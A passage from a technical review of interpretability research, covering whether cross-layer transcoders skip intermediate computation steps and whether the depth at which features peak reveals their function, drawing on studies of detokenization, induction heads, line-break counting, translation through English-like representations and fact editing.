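If a and b differ, either e or f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The network has no attention, and each of the nine values has its own direction in the stream.

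The researchers then trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer learned to read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. But with enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer wrote the outputs of both layers directly from a, b, c and d.

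Four of these eight features each respond to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the others respond when one of the XORs is false, so the transcoder replaced a calculation with a lookup table. It needs a separate feature for each true case because a feature applies a threshold to a weighted sum. If a feature is active on (1, −1) and (−1, 1), it must also be active on (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so no single feature can detect an XOR.

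The second layer of the network combines the results of the first into a new result. If researchers removed the second-layer neuron, nothing would write the answer, and if they cut the connection between the layers, the network would fail. But the profile of one of the features for a true case extends over both layers, so a researcher would naturally, and wrongly, conclude that the network detects something in the first layer and keeps writing it in the second.

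### Why the penalty rewards the shortcut

The sparsity penalty rises much more when a second feature activates than when an active feature gains another output vector. Suppose that c·‖d‖·a equals 1 for a feature that writes to a single layer. Two such features, one per layer, have a total penalty of tanh(1) + tanh(1), or about 1.52 in units of λ. If one feature writes the same amounts to both layers, its joined output vector is √2 times as long, and its penalty is tanh(√2), or about 0.89. Both arrangements reconstruct the outputs equally well, but the single feature's penalty is more than 40 per cent lower, so training favours this shortcut.

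Using one feature across several layers, instead of a separate feature for each, reduces the penalty more as the number of layers grows. Even without tanh, the penalty for a feature with output vectors of equal length at nine layers is only three times the penalty for a feature with one such vector, whereas nine separate features would have nine times the penalty. Crosscoders usually add up the lengths of a feature's output vectors, so sharing a feature across layers doesn't reduce their penalty in this way.

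A lookup table needs many features in total but few active ones on any token. The penalty applies only to active features, so the size of the dictionary is what limits the table. With ten XORs instead of two, the table would need 1,024 features for the true cases alone. This size limit should prevent a transcoder from collapsing some calculations, although real dictionaries have millions of features.

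The XOR network shows that cross-layer transcoders can collapse intermediate steps, but they retain such steps in some larger models. For the sum 36 + 59 in Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features for final digits of 6 and 9, which feed into a feature for that combination and then into features for sums ending in 5. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the units digit changed.

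### Evidence from language models

The paper with the XOR example also looks for this shift in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using both kinds of transcoder with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which were trained together on a combined loss to make the comparison fair, the number was similar at every layer. The difference therefore comes from letting features write to later layers, not from GPT-2's activations alone.

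They also compared existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts, including memorised passages, news articles and sentences they wrote themselves. For each graph, they added up the positive edges from features at layers 0 to n and divided by the total for all layers. With per-layer transcoders, this share rose roughly linearly with n. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1.

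We would expect both results if cross-layer transcoders skip intermediate steps, but also if they correctly merge chains of amplification, since a merged feature counts towards the layer where it reads. In the Copenhagen example, the method was meant to move the chain to layer 1. The results show that early starts are partly a product of the dictionary, but not how many of the merged chains contained a real calculation.

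Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and it predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In a case study of this prediction, the researchers used per-layer transcoders and found two groups of late features at the word "or". One group promotes forms of "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they account for the prediction, which suggests that the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a memorised correction.

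The verb-list features were also active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new texts that contained lists of verbs, and in none of 20 control texts. Steering them negatively changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on the verbs in a licence the researchers made up.

The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder. Its features for "sell" connected mainly to features at layers 0 and 1, which respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. A researcher with only this graph would conclude that the model looks up the licence word by word. Steering along the directions of the verb-list features can change a verb's form in the real model, so the cross-layer account seems to be missing something. But this doesn't prove that the model relies on those directions when it recites the licence, and the researchers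 accept that the step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

Per-layer transcoders can learn mechanisms that the model doesn't use. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a single-layer transcoder on a network that computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. When one input made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that input, although the network treats it like any other. Fewer features are then active, because this one replaces three others. The MIT licence appears in many files, so a per-layer or cross-layer transcoder might memorise it even if the model didn't.

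### Objections and attempted fixes

In an online discussion of the study, one reader argued that a transcoder's mechanism matters only if it makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reader suggested testing the XOR network on inputs other than +1 and −1. The researchers liked the idea but replied that two mechanisms can agree on every input and still differ, just as there are several correct ways to multiply.

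In this case, the lookup table and the real network can give different outputs on inputs outside the training set. Suppose the lookup table's feature for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and the other three true cases have features of the same form. Their sum matches i on all 16 training inputs. Now set a to 2, b to −1, and both c and d to 1. In the real network, e is 2 and the other three first-layer neurons are 0, so i is 1. In the lookup table, every feature is 0. The trained transcoder's weights may differ from these, but a perfect match on the training inputs doesn't guarantee the right output elsewhere.

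Another reader thought that the XOR task could be solved correctly in one layer, and that the licence example might only show that one transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers answered that a one-layer account cannot be faithful to a network that takes two steps, and that their argument is about what the training objective encourages. They were working on further case studies. The abstract of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* still describes the evidence from real language models as preliminary.

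The fix they considered most promising is to penalise the length of each layer's output vector separately. A third reader had tried something similar on Qwen 3, but added the lengths before applying tanh, and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. This may be because tanh levels off as its input grows. In the example above, the summed length would be 2, and tanh(2) is about 0.96, well below the penalty of 1.52 for two features. Applying tanh to each layer's length before adding would make the two penalties equal.

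Not all current transcoders use this penalty. McDougall and colleagues penalise the number of active features when it departs from a target. Their penalty doesn't depend on how many layers each active feature writes to, so the incentive to skip steps may be at least as strong.

The researchers also proposed limiting each feature to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of sets of output vectors from 3,240 to about 400 and would prevent the longest shortcuts, though a feature could still skip a step within those five layers. Olah proposes training the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the real MLP block does. This removed the memorised feature in his example, but he expects a perfect match would be undesirable in real models, where superposition blurs those responses.

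The most detailed later test, on Qwen3-8B-Base, found a milder shift than in GPT-2. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, fixed the total number of active features at 360 per token and let training distribute them over the model's 36 layers. The middle layers received the most, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16. These layers are also the hardest to reconstruct. Between layers 5 and 27, a layer's share of the features correlated at 0.85 with the reconstruction error it had when every layer was given ten active features.

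The first layers still received more features than their low error would suggest, with 13.8 at layer 3, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to how easily early features can write to later layers. A transcoder with JumpReLU also peaked at layer 16, but its layers ranged from 1.4 to 28.5 active features. The number of features that start at a given depth therefore depends considerably on the training method, even for the same model.

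Giving every layer exactly ten active features removes the imbalance with little loss in performance. Unexplained variance rose from 27.1 to 27.6 per cent, and the average replacement score fell from 0.62 to 0.58. But a late feature can be active without representing the step the model takes there, and replacement scores can't be used to tell whether it does. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model using its open-source library, but the XOR transcoder reproduced its network perfectly with the wrong mechanism.

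To decide whether a long profile hides a separate step, the researchers suggest blocking the early layer's effect on the later one in the real model. If the later layer still writes the same thing, the two layers work in parallel and one feature can fairly describe both. If it stops, the later layer depended on the earlier one, but it might only have been amplifying the same feature, as in the Copenhagen chain. They would then check whether the two layers write in different directions. Since a model can also rotate a feature without changing its meaning, it would be safer to also test whether later layers respond differently to the two vectors.

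## Known mechanisms for word meaning and for long-range tracking, and the depths at which they work

The XOR network was a good test of transcoders because the researchers had set its mechanism by hand. A language model's mechanisms aren't known in advance, but researchers have used ablation and activation patching to establish what the components of a few mechanisms do and at which layers. These cases can test the rule that people took from the BERT study, that an early peak indicates word meaning and a late peak indicates long-range tracking.

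Full trajectories are rare for these mechanisms, so the comparison has to use the layers where the model writes or uses a result. This favours the rule, because it ignores dilution, rotation and the choice of dictionary, and tests only whether the depth at which a mechanism works shows what kind of work it does.

### Assembling words from pieces

Tokenizers split many words into pieces that mean little on their own. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, "northeastern" becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model has to combine these pieces before it can represent the word, a process researchers call detokenization.

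*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced this process by artificially splitting words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. It compared the residual stream at the last piece of each split word with the stream for the unsplit word, near the end of the network. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or", so the model had recovered "poor", but only 0.48 for "err" + "or". The study then copied the activations of individual components from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards "poor".

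Copying the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, as numbering starts at 0) closed 53 per cent of the gap, more than any other component at any layer. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output had almost no effect, while copying the MLP output at layer 1 closed 53 per cent of the gap. Attention therefore brings information about the first piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. By layer 2, the stream at the last piece contained enough information to close 80 per cent of the gap. Words split into six pieces took until layer 6.

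The whole word is easiest to read at a later layer. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took activations from the last piece of a word in the same model and inserted them into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. This worked best with activations from layers 5 to 7, where the model repeated 64 per cent of the words. In another test, they looked for the vocabulary item whose input vector was closest to the activation. This was the right word most often around layer 15, in more than 80 per cent of cases. Part of the difference may come from the words, since the first test used words that the tokenizer always splits and the second used words that were split artificially. Still, a trajectory based on the second measure would peak in the middle of the network, more than ten layers after the model had mostly combined the pieces into a word.

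Kaplan and colleagues also confirmed that the model depends on the assembled word. They split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals. Accuracy fell from 88 to 41 per cent when they deleted the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, in about 5 per cent of layers, but only to 74 per cent when they deleted random MLP outputs.

As a model combines several tokens into one word or name, information about the individual tokens fades. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to recover the current token and its neighbours from each layer's activations. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name like "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, for both the current token and the preceding ones. Other tokens showed no such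 drop. A feature for the token "Wars" would therefore peak early in this setting, and the peak would be a good sign that the model is building a larger unit. But the feature represents the token rather than the meaning of the whole name, and it fades as that meaning appears.

Feucht and colleagues turned this pattern into a detector. It scores a sequence of tokens by averaging how much the probes' confidence in the tokens inside the sequence falls between layers 1 and 9, then subtracting any fall for tokens outside it. This is an inference from the shape of a curve to a function, with a measured success rate. On Wikipedia text, about 45 per cent of the sequences it picked out in Llama 2 7B were multi-token words or names. In its successor, Llama 3 8B, only 5 per cent were. These figures are somewhat too low, because some of the other sequences, like "gold medalists", are plausible units too.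 But the detector also missed nearly all the multi-token words in the text.

The rule holds most clearly for word assembly. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families, always within the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) identifies parts of the process from a model's weights alone.

### Where decoder models settle word senses

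An assembled word can still have several senses, and this ambiguity is closer to what Yun and colleagues meant by their "left" factor. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained probes at each layer to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and another about a robbery. In several families of decoder models, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell.

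*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) also points to the middle layers in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. According to the summary in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), the activations for a word's two senses were most distinct in the middle layers and became similar again by the end, while the models' predictions for the two senses kept moving apart. The researchers supported this with causal tests using activation patching and layer ablation.

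So by this measure, the distinction between the senses weakens while its effect on the output grows. This can happen because comparing whole activation vectors gives little weight to small differences, even when the output matrix turns them into large differences in score. Suppose two activations share a component of size 100 and differ only along one direction, with +5 in the first and −5 in the second. Their cosine similarity is 0.995, so they look almost identical. But if the output matrix uses that direction to score "water", the two senses give "water" very different scores.

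The best layer for telling senses apart also depends on the model and the measure. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) gives a score based on cosine similarity, in which lower values mean clearer separation:

| Layer | GPT-2 | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.735 | 0.662 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 0.446 | 0.398 | 0.367 |
| 6 | 0.423 | 0.367 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.462 | 0.225 | 0.309 |
| 11 | 0.290 | 0.209 | 0.542 |

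ELECTRA, which processes text in both directions like BERT, separates word senses best at layer 6 and then loses most of that separation. GPT-2 separates them best at the last layer, which conflicts with the mid-network peak that the other study found in GPT-2 Small. In BERT, separation keeps improving long after layer 4, where the "left" factor has already become selective for the verb.

Some of the difference between BERT and decoder models probably comes from the text they can use. In "he left the country", a decoder's activation at "left" can't reflect "the country" because a decoder can use only the current and earlier words. The model has to resolve the word's sense at later positions, which a curve plotted at the ambiguous word will miss.

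None of these results fits the rule well. In decoder models, the separation of word senses mostly peaks in the middle or final layers, so someone who looked for it among the early peaks would miss it.

### Neurons with more than one meaning

Circuit studies of individual neurons address the related question of whether one component can serve several meanings. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which upstream neurons activate a given neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and how downstream neurons use its output. They grouped each neuron's uses into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One exception responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

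A neuron sits at one layer whichever mode is active, so depth can't distinguish its modes. But Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron activates, the more the model depends on it. Deleting the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. This supports the premise that strength reflects use, at least for comparisons within one neuron. It is weaker evidence on whether a feature matters more at the layer where it is strongest.

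Late neurons can also have word-level roles. The neuron that adds "John" in Llama 3.1 8B, which Shone and Dunlap examined, is at layer 28 of 32. The rule would misclassify it as a long-range tracker. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John, so it would not have corrected the mistake.

### Induction heads

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described how induction heads continue repeated text in models with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. Suppose a text contains the unusual name "Vexlin", which the tokenizer splits into "Vex" and "lin". When "Vex" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "lin" next.

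1. In the first layer, a "previous-token" head at "lin" attends to the token before it and adds a vector to the stream that marks the position as "preceded by Vex".
2. In the second layer, an induction head at the new "Vex" searches for a position with this mark. It finds "lin", copies it and raises its score as the next token.

The algorithm works for names the model has never seen, because it relies on the match rather than on knowledge of the name. It needs two layers, because the second head reads what the first one wrote, but neither layer has to be late in the model. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, later removed these heads from small models and found that they became much worse at using earlier text to predict later tokens.

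In larger models, induction heads can appear in any layer from the second onwards. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the 12-layer GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Counting layers from 0, they found induction heads in layers 5 and 6, and in layers 0 and 3 they found "duplicate-token" heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has already occurred.

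The two mentions of "John" are only a few tokens apart, so this sentence isn't a demanding test of long-range tracking. But attention can reach any earlier token, and the heads detect repetition by the same kind of match at any distance. A model can therefore detect repeated words in its first layer, whereas Yun and colleagues' repetition factor peaked late in BERT. Both findings can hold if BERT's factor reflects something computed from the first match, such as the repetition of a whole phrase.

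### Counting characters in a line

The strongest counterexample comes from text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, a model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long lines usually are in the document, and whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, the line has 42 characters, the limit is 50 and the next word is "aluminum", so the model predicts a line break.

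The character count forms in the earliest layers. Several attention heads in layer 0 estimate the distance from the last line break. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the line break. Further along, it spreads its attention over the recent tokens. The amount of attention on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed, and multiplying that number by the average token length of about four characters gives an estimate of the count. The head then adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Different heads start to spread their attention at different distances, so their sum is more precise than any one of them. Five heads in layer 0 explain 93 per cent of the variance in the count, and eleven heads in layers 0 and 1 explain 97 per cent.

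After layer 1, a linear probe on the residual stream explains 98.5 per cent of the variance in the line's character count. Gurnee and colleagues found that the count lies along a curve in about six dimensions of the stream. To test whether the model uses the count, they removed these dimensions at one early layer, which increased the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the count with a different one at three early layers, which changed whether the model broke the line between "called" and "aluminum".

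Later attention heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines. Their output activates features for the number of characters left. Near the end of the network, other features combine that number with the length of the planned next word and activate only if the word won't fit.

The count spans up to 150 characters, or nearly 40 tokens, and is unrelated to what the words mean. Yet its features are in layers 1 and 2, so under the rule they would be classified as word-meaning features. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also describes a curve of this kind at layer 5 of a different model. The features for the final decision come late, so the rule would be correct for them. A researcher who knew only the depths would conclude that the model first handles word meaning and then tracks something over a long distance, but both steps are part of the same calculation about line length.

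Such functions are hard to identify from the outside, as Gurnee and colleagues found. They first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They later found dozens of relevant features, but the texts that activated these features looked much alike. The differences between the features became clear only when the researchers tested them on artificial texts with known line widths.

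### Binding attributes to entities

If a text says that Ann has a green coat and Ben a blue one, a model has to track which colour goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add matching vectors to the entity and to its attribute, which work like shared labels. When they swapped the labels, a model swapped the attributes in its answers. They intervened on a token's activations at all layers together, so the experiment doesn't show at which depth the labels matter.

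Answering a question about binding takes at least two steps in some models. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) describes giving Llama 3 70B short stories in which two characters fill different containers with different drinks. To say what a character believes is in a container, the model first retrieves a label for the right drink, then uses the label to retrieve the drink itself. The second step needs the result of the first, so it has to come at a later layer. The labels must be in place before either step.

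Binding therefore has no single depth to compare with the rule. The label's curve at the drink's position might peak early, while the drink's curve at the final position would rise only after the second lookup.

### Stages of inference

The best case for the weaker claim, that depth makes some functions more likely than others, comes from Lad and colleagues. They studied five families of decoder models with 12 to 48 layers and proposed four overlapping stages:

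1. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Middle layers build features for meaning, facts and context.
3. From about halfway, the model converts these features into candidates for the next token.
4. The last layers suppress unlikely candidates and adjust the model's confidence.

Several kinds of evidence support this division. Deleting the first layer ruined every model's predictions. MLP neurons that promote particular tokens began to appear around the midpoint and were most common about 85 per cent of the way through, after which neurons that suppress tokens outnumbered them. Attention went mainly to nearby tokens in early layers and became less local with depth. This last finding best supports the idea that long-range work happens late, but it is an average over heads, and the heads that count characters attend to the last line break starting in layer 0.

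The stages are too broad to justify reading much into small differences in peak layer. When Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions, with the middle layers especially robust. If a model works almost as well with layers 14 and 15 swapped, it probably matters little which of the two a feature peaks at.

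The stages also differ from the original rule in that long-range tracking has no stage of its own and late features often concern the next token. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) reports 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle and late layers, that are active mainly in one language. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language, and amplifying them could switch the model's output to that language. A text's language usually stays the same over a long passage, so the rule is partly right about these features. But a single word is often enough to identify a language, and the features may mainly help the model choose words in that language.

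### Relative and absolute depth

"Early" can mean a small number of layers or a small share of the network. Layer 6 is halfway through a 12-layer model but an eighth of the way through a 48-layer one. A mechanism that needs a fixed number of steps can stay at the same layer as models get deeper, in which case its relative depth shrinks. Induction, for example, needs two layers in a model of any size, so a two-layer model has to do it in its last layer.

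Word assembly also seems to depend more on the number of steps than on the size of the model. Busigin and Pinter found that it takes 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and 5 to 10 layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Neither the number of layers nor the number of parameters explained the difference. Busigin and Pinter suspect that models with learned position vectors first have to work out which tokens are next to each other, but they haven't tested this.

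Relative depth describes the later stages better. Neurons that promote tokens appear around the midpoint in models with quite different numbers of layers, perhaps because promoting tokens depends on how many layers remain before the output. A rule for inferring function from where activation peaks might therefore need to count layers from the start for some functions and use proportions of total depth for others. A researcher would already have to know something about the function to choose between the two.

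### Hits and misses

The table applies the original rule to each case. "None" means the mechanism works at a middle depth or at several depths, where the rule gives no clear prediction.

| Mechanism and model | Evidence for its function | Depth | Rule's guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word assembly, Llama 2 7B (Busigin and Pinter) | Activation patching, ablation | Mostly layers 1–2 of 32 | Word meaning | Hit |
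| Word senses, three decoder models (*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*) | Activation patching, layer ablation | Middle layers | None | Miss |
| Neuron for "John", Llama 3.1 8B (Shone and Dunlap) | Lens readings, interventions on neurons | Layer 28 of 32 | Long-range tracking | Miss |
| Duplicate-token heads, GPT-2 Small | Activation patching | Layers 0 and 3 of 12 | Word meaning | Miss |
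| Induction heads, GPT-2 Small | Activation patching | Layers 5 and 6 of 12 | None | Miss |
| Character count, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Gurnee and colleagues) | Ablation, replacement of the count | Layers 0–1 | Word meaning | Miss |
| Line-break decision, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Gurnee and colleagues) | Attribution graph, interventions on its inputs | Late layers | Long-range tracking | Hit |
| Language-specific features, Llama 3.2 1B (Andrylie and colleagues) | Steering | Middle to late layers | Long-range tracking | Partial |
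| Entity binding, several models | Activation patching | Several depths | None | No test |

The five misses refute the strong claim that depth alone reveals what a feature is for. The character count alone would be a serious problem for that claim. But we can't conclude from two hits and five misses that the rule is usually wrong, because researchers choose mechanisms they have some hope of understanding. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that their mechanism was unusually clear because line breaking is a task that models do well. Estimating the rule's error rate would require a blind test on randomly drawn features.

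## Interventions at each depth compared with strength

Researchers established most of the mechanisms in the table by changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on its output. Repeating such an intervention at every layer gives a causal-effect curve for a feature. Comparing this curve with the feature's strength curve is the most direct test of the premise that a model relies on a feature most at the layers where the feature is strongest.

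### How to draw a causal-effect curve

Let m be a number that summarises the output, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Let φ be the feature's direction, with length one, and s(ℓ) = φ·h(ℓ) its strength. Each of the three standard interventions changes the stream along φ and lets the later layers run as usual:

- Ablation replaces h(ℓ) with h(ℓ) − s(ℓ)φ.
- Activation patching replaces it with h(ℓ) + (s′(ℓ) − s(ℓ))φ, where s′(ℓ) is the feature's strength in a different text.
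- Steering replaces it with h(ℓ) + αφ, where the researcher chooses α.

The effect at layer ℓ is the resulting change in m. Ablation tests whether the output depends on the feature in this text, and patching tests whether the feature's value determines which of two outputs the model produces. Steering shows how the direction can affect the output, even in texts where the model wouldn't have used it.

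For small changes, the effect of an ablation is roughly s(ℓ)·g(ℓ), where g(ℓ) is the change in m per unit of φ. An ablation curve therefore depends on the feature's strength as well as the output's sensitivity to it. If the output is equally sensitive at two layers but the feature is twice as strong at one, ablation there has twice the effect. Steering by a fixed amount measures g(ℓ) alone, but the same α is a smaller change relative to the stream at late layers, where the stream's norm is larger. When Kaneko and colleagues compared dictionaries, they adjusted the steering strength until each method shifted the output probabilities by the same total amount, and only then compared the effects on sentiment and truthfulness. The same adjustment would make layers comparable.

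Removing a component from the residual stream also removes it for every later layer. The table shows a made-up feature that one block writes at layer 4 and one block reads at layer 12.

| Ablation after layer | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative strength before ablation | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Change in m | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Intervening on the feature has the same effect at every layer from 4 to 11. The effect falls at layer 12 because the block that uses the feature has already read it by then. This fall, rather than the peak, therefore shows where the model uses the feature.

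If the effect falls just after strength peaks, the model probably uses the feature near its peak, as the original inference assumes. If strength peaks long before the effect falls, the model computes the feature early and stores it, so the peak at best shows where the model computes it. If the effect falls before strength peaks, the later strength may be a by-product that the model doesn't need, or the strength measure may detect the feature only after the model has converted it into another form.

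### The English peak in Llama-2

Meta's Llama-2 models can translate French words into Chinese, though their training text was about 90 per cent English and only 0.13 per cent Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave the models four translated words and a fifth to translate, then applied the logit lens at the last position in every layer. They chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations so they could compare the probabilities of the two words directly.

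In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the output. The Chinese word's probability meanwhile grew slowly, then rose sharply in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in a sentence-completion task and in all three model sizes.

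One explanation is that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer another, in which the middle layers represent concepts that languages share, and these concepts lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English. They support it with a measure called token energy, E, which compares the stream's alignment with the vocabulary's output vectors to the alignment of those vectors with one another:

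E² = (average cos² between the stream and a token's vector) / (average cos² between two tokens' vectors)

In the 80-layer model, E stayed around 20 per cent until layer 70, including the thirty layers where English dominated, and then rose to about 30 per cent. Most of the stream was therefore in directions that the logit lens barely registers. The English peak describes only a small part of the activation, and E doesn't show what the rest contains.

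Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching on the 32-layer version. One prompt was to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another was to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the stream at the last token of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts.

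| Layer of the patch | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Anything that reaches the last position after the patch still comes from the "lemon" prompt. A patch at layer 14 changes the language but not the word, so the output language must already be there and the concept must arrive later. The concept arrives from about layer 16, which fits the rise of the English word in the middle of the network. But the output language is in place by layer 12, roughly 15 layers before the Chinese word rises sharply under the lens, so from the lens alone we would think that the model turns to Chinese only at the end.

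This order may be specific to translation. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order, with the concept first and the language second.

They then tested whether the concept itself depends on the input language. They took activations for the same word from five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages, and averaged them. If each activation is the sum of a shared concept and a language component, the average is

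concept + (sum of the five language components) / 5

and the concept survives intact. If the model has a separate version of the concept for each language, the average should be a confusing mixture. The model translated the averaged concept into Chinese even better than a concept from a single prompt. The improvement also appeared in five other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained to be multilingual.

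These results are strong evidence against a separate translation process for every pair of languages, but weaker evidence against translation through English. Averaging would also do no harm if the model first converted each of the five words into the same English-specific representation.

Later interventions show that the English-like representations do affect the output. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found that steering worked better with vectors computed from English text than with vectors from the language of the input and output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped these for "long" and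 "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". But lens labels are the tokens a direction promotes, so a shared concept of bigness that lay near the English word would give the same result.

The peak also depends on the model and the measure. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports that English dominates the middle and upper layers of Llama-2, whereas the same layers of BLOOM, a multilingual model, show a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026), Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut found that English competed less with the target language in Aya 23 than in Llama-2, and less still in the more multilingual Apertus. When they applied several methods to the same activations, the logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the tuned lens and a method that compares each activation with typical activations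 for each language favoured the language of the task.

The best explanation for these results seems to be that models trained mostly on English have shared concepts that lean towards English. The English peak correctly marks the depth at which the concept becomes available at the last position, but the "English" label reflects the lens and the training text more than a translation step.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

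*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the layer where patching locates information is also the best place to change it. The experiments use GPT-J, an open 28-layer model, and 652 facts that it completes correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually destroys the right answer, and then restored the original MLP outputs in a window of five layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

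(p(restored) − p(noised)) / (p(original) − p(noised))

For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring a window raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be 0.5, because half of the lost probability would be recovered. Each layer's tracing effect was the largest effect at any token.

The experiments changed facts with ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Success was the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the maximum possible rise. ROME usually edits layer 6 in GPT-J, and related methods edit layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many facts at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

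The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and three other kinds of edit, using four editing methods. The choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average in these tests, which left more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit closely imitated causal tracing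 by forcing the model to give the right answer from a noised subject.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, since it measures where the activations carry the information rather than where a change to the weights works best.

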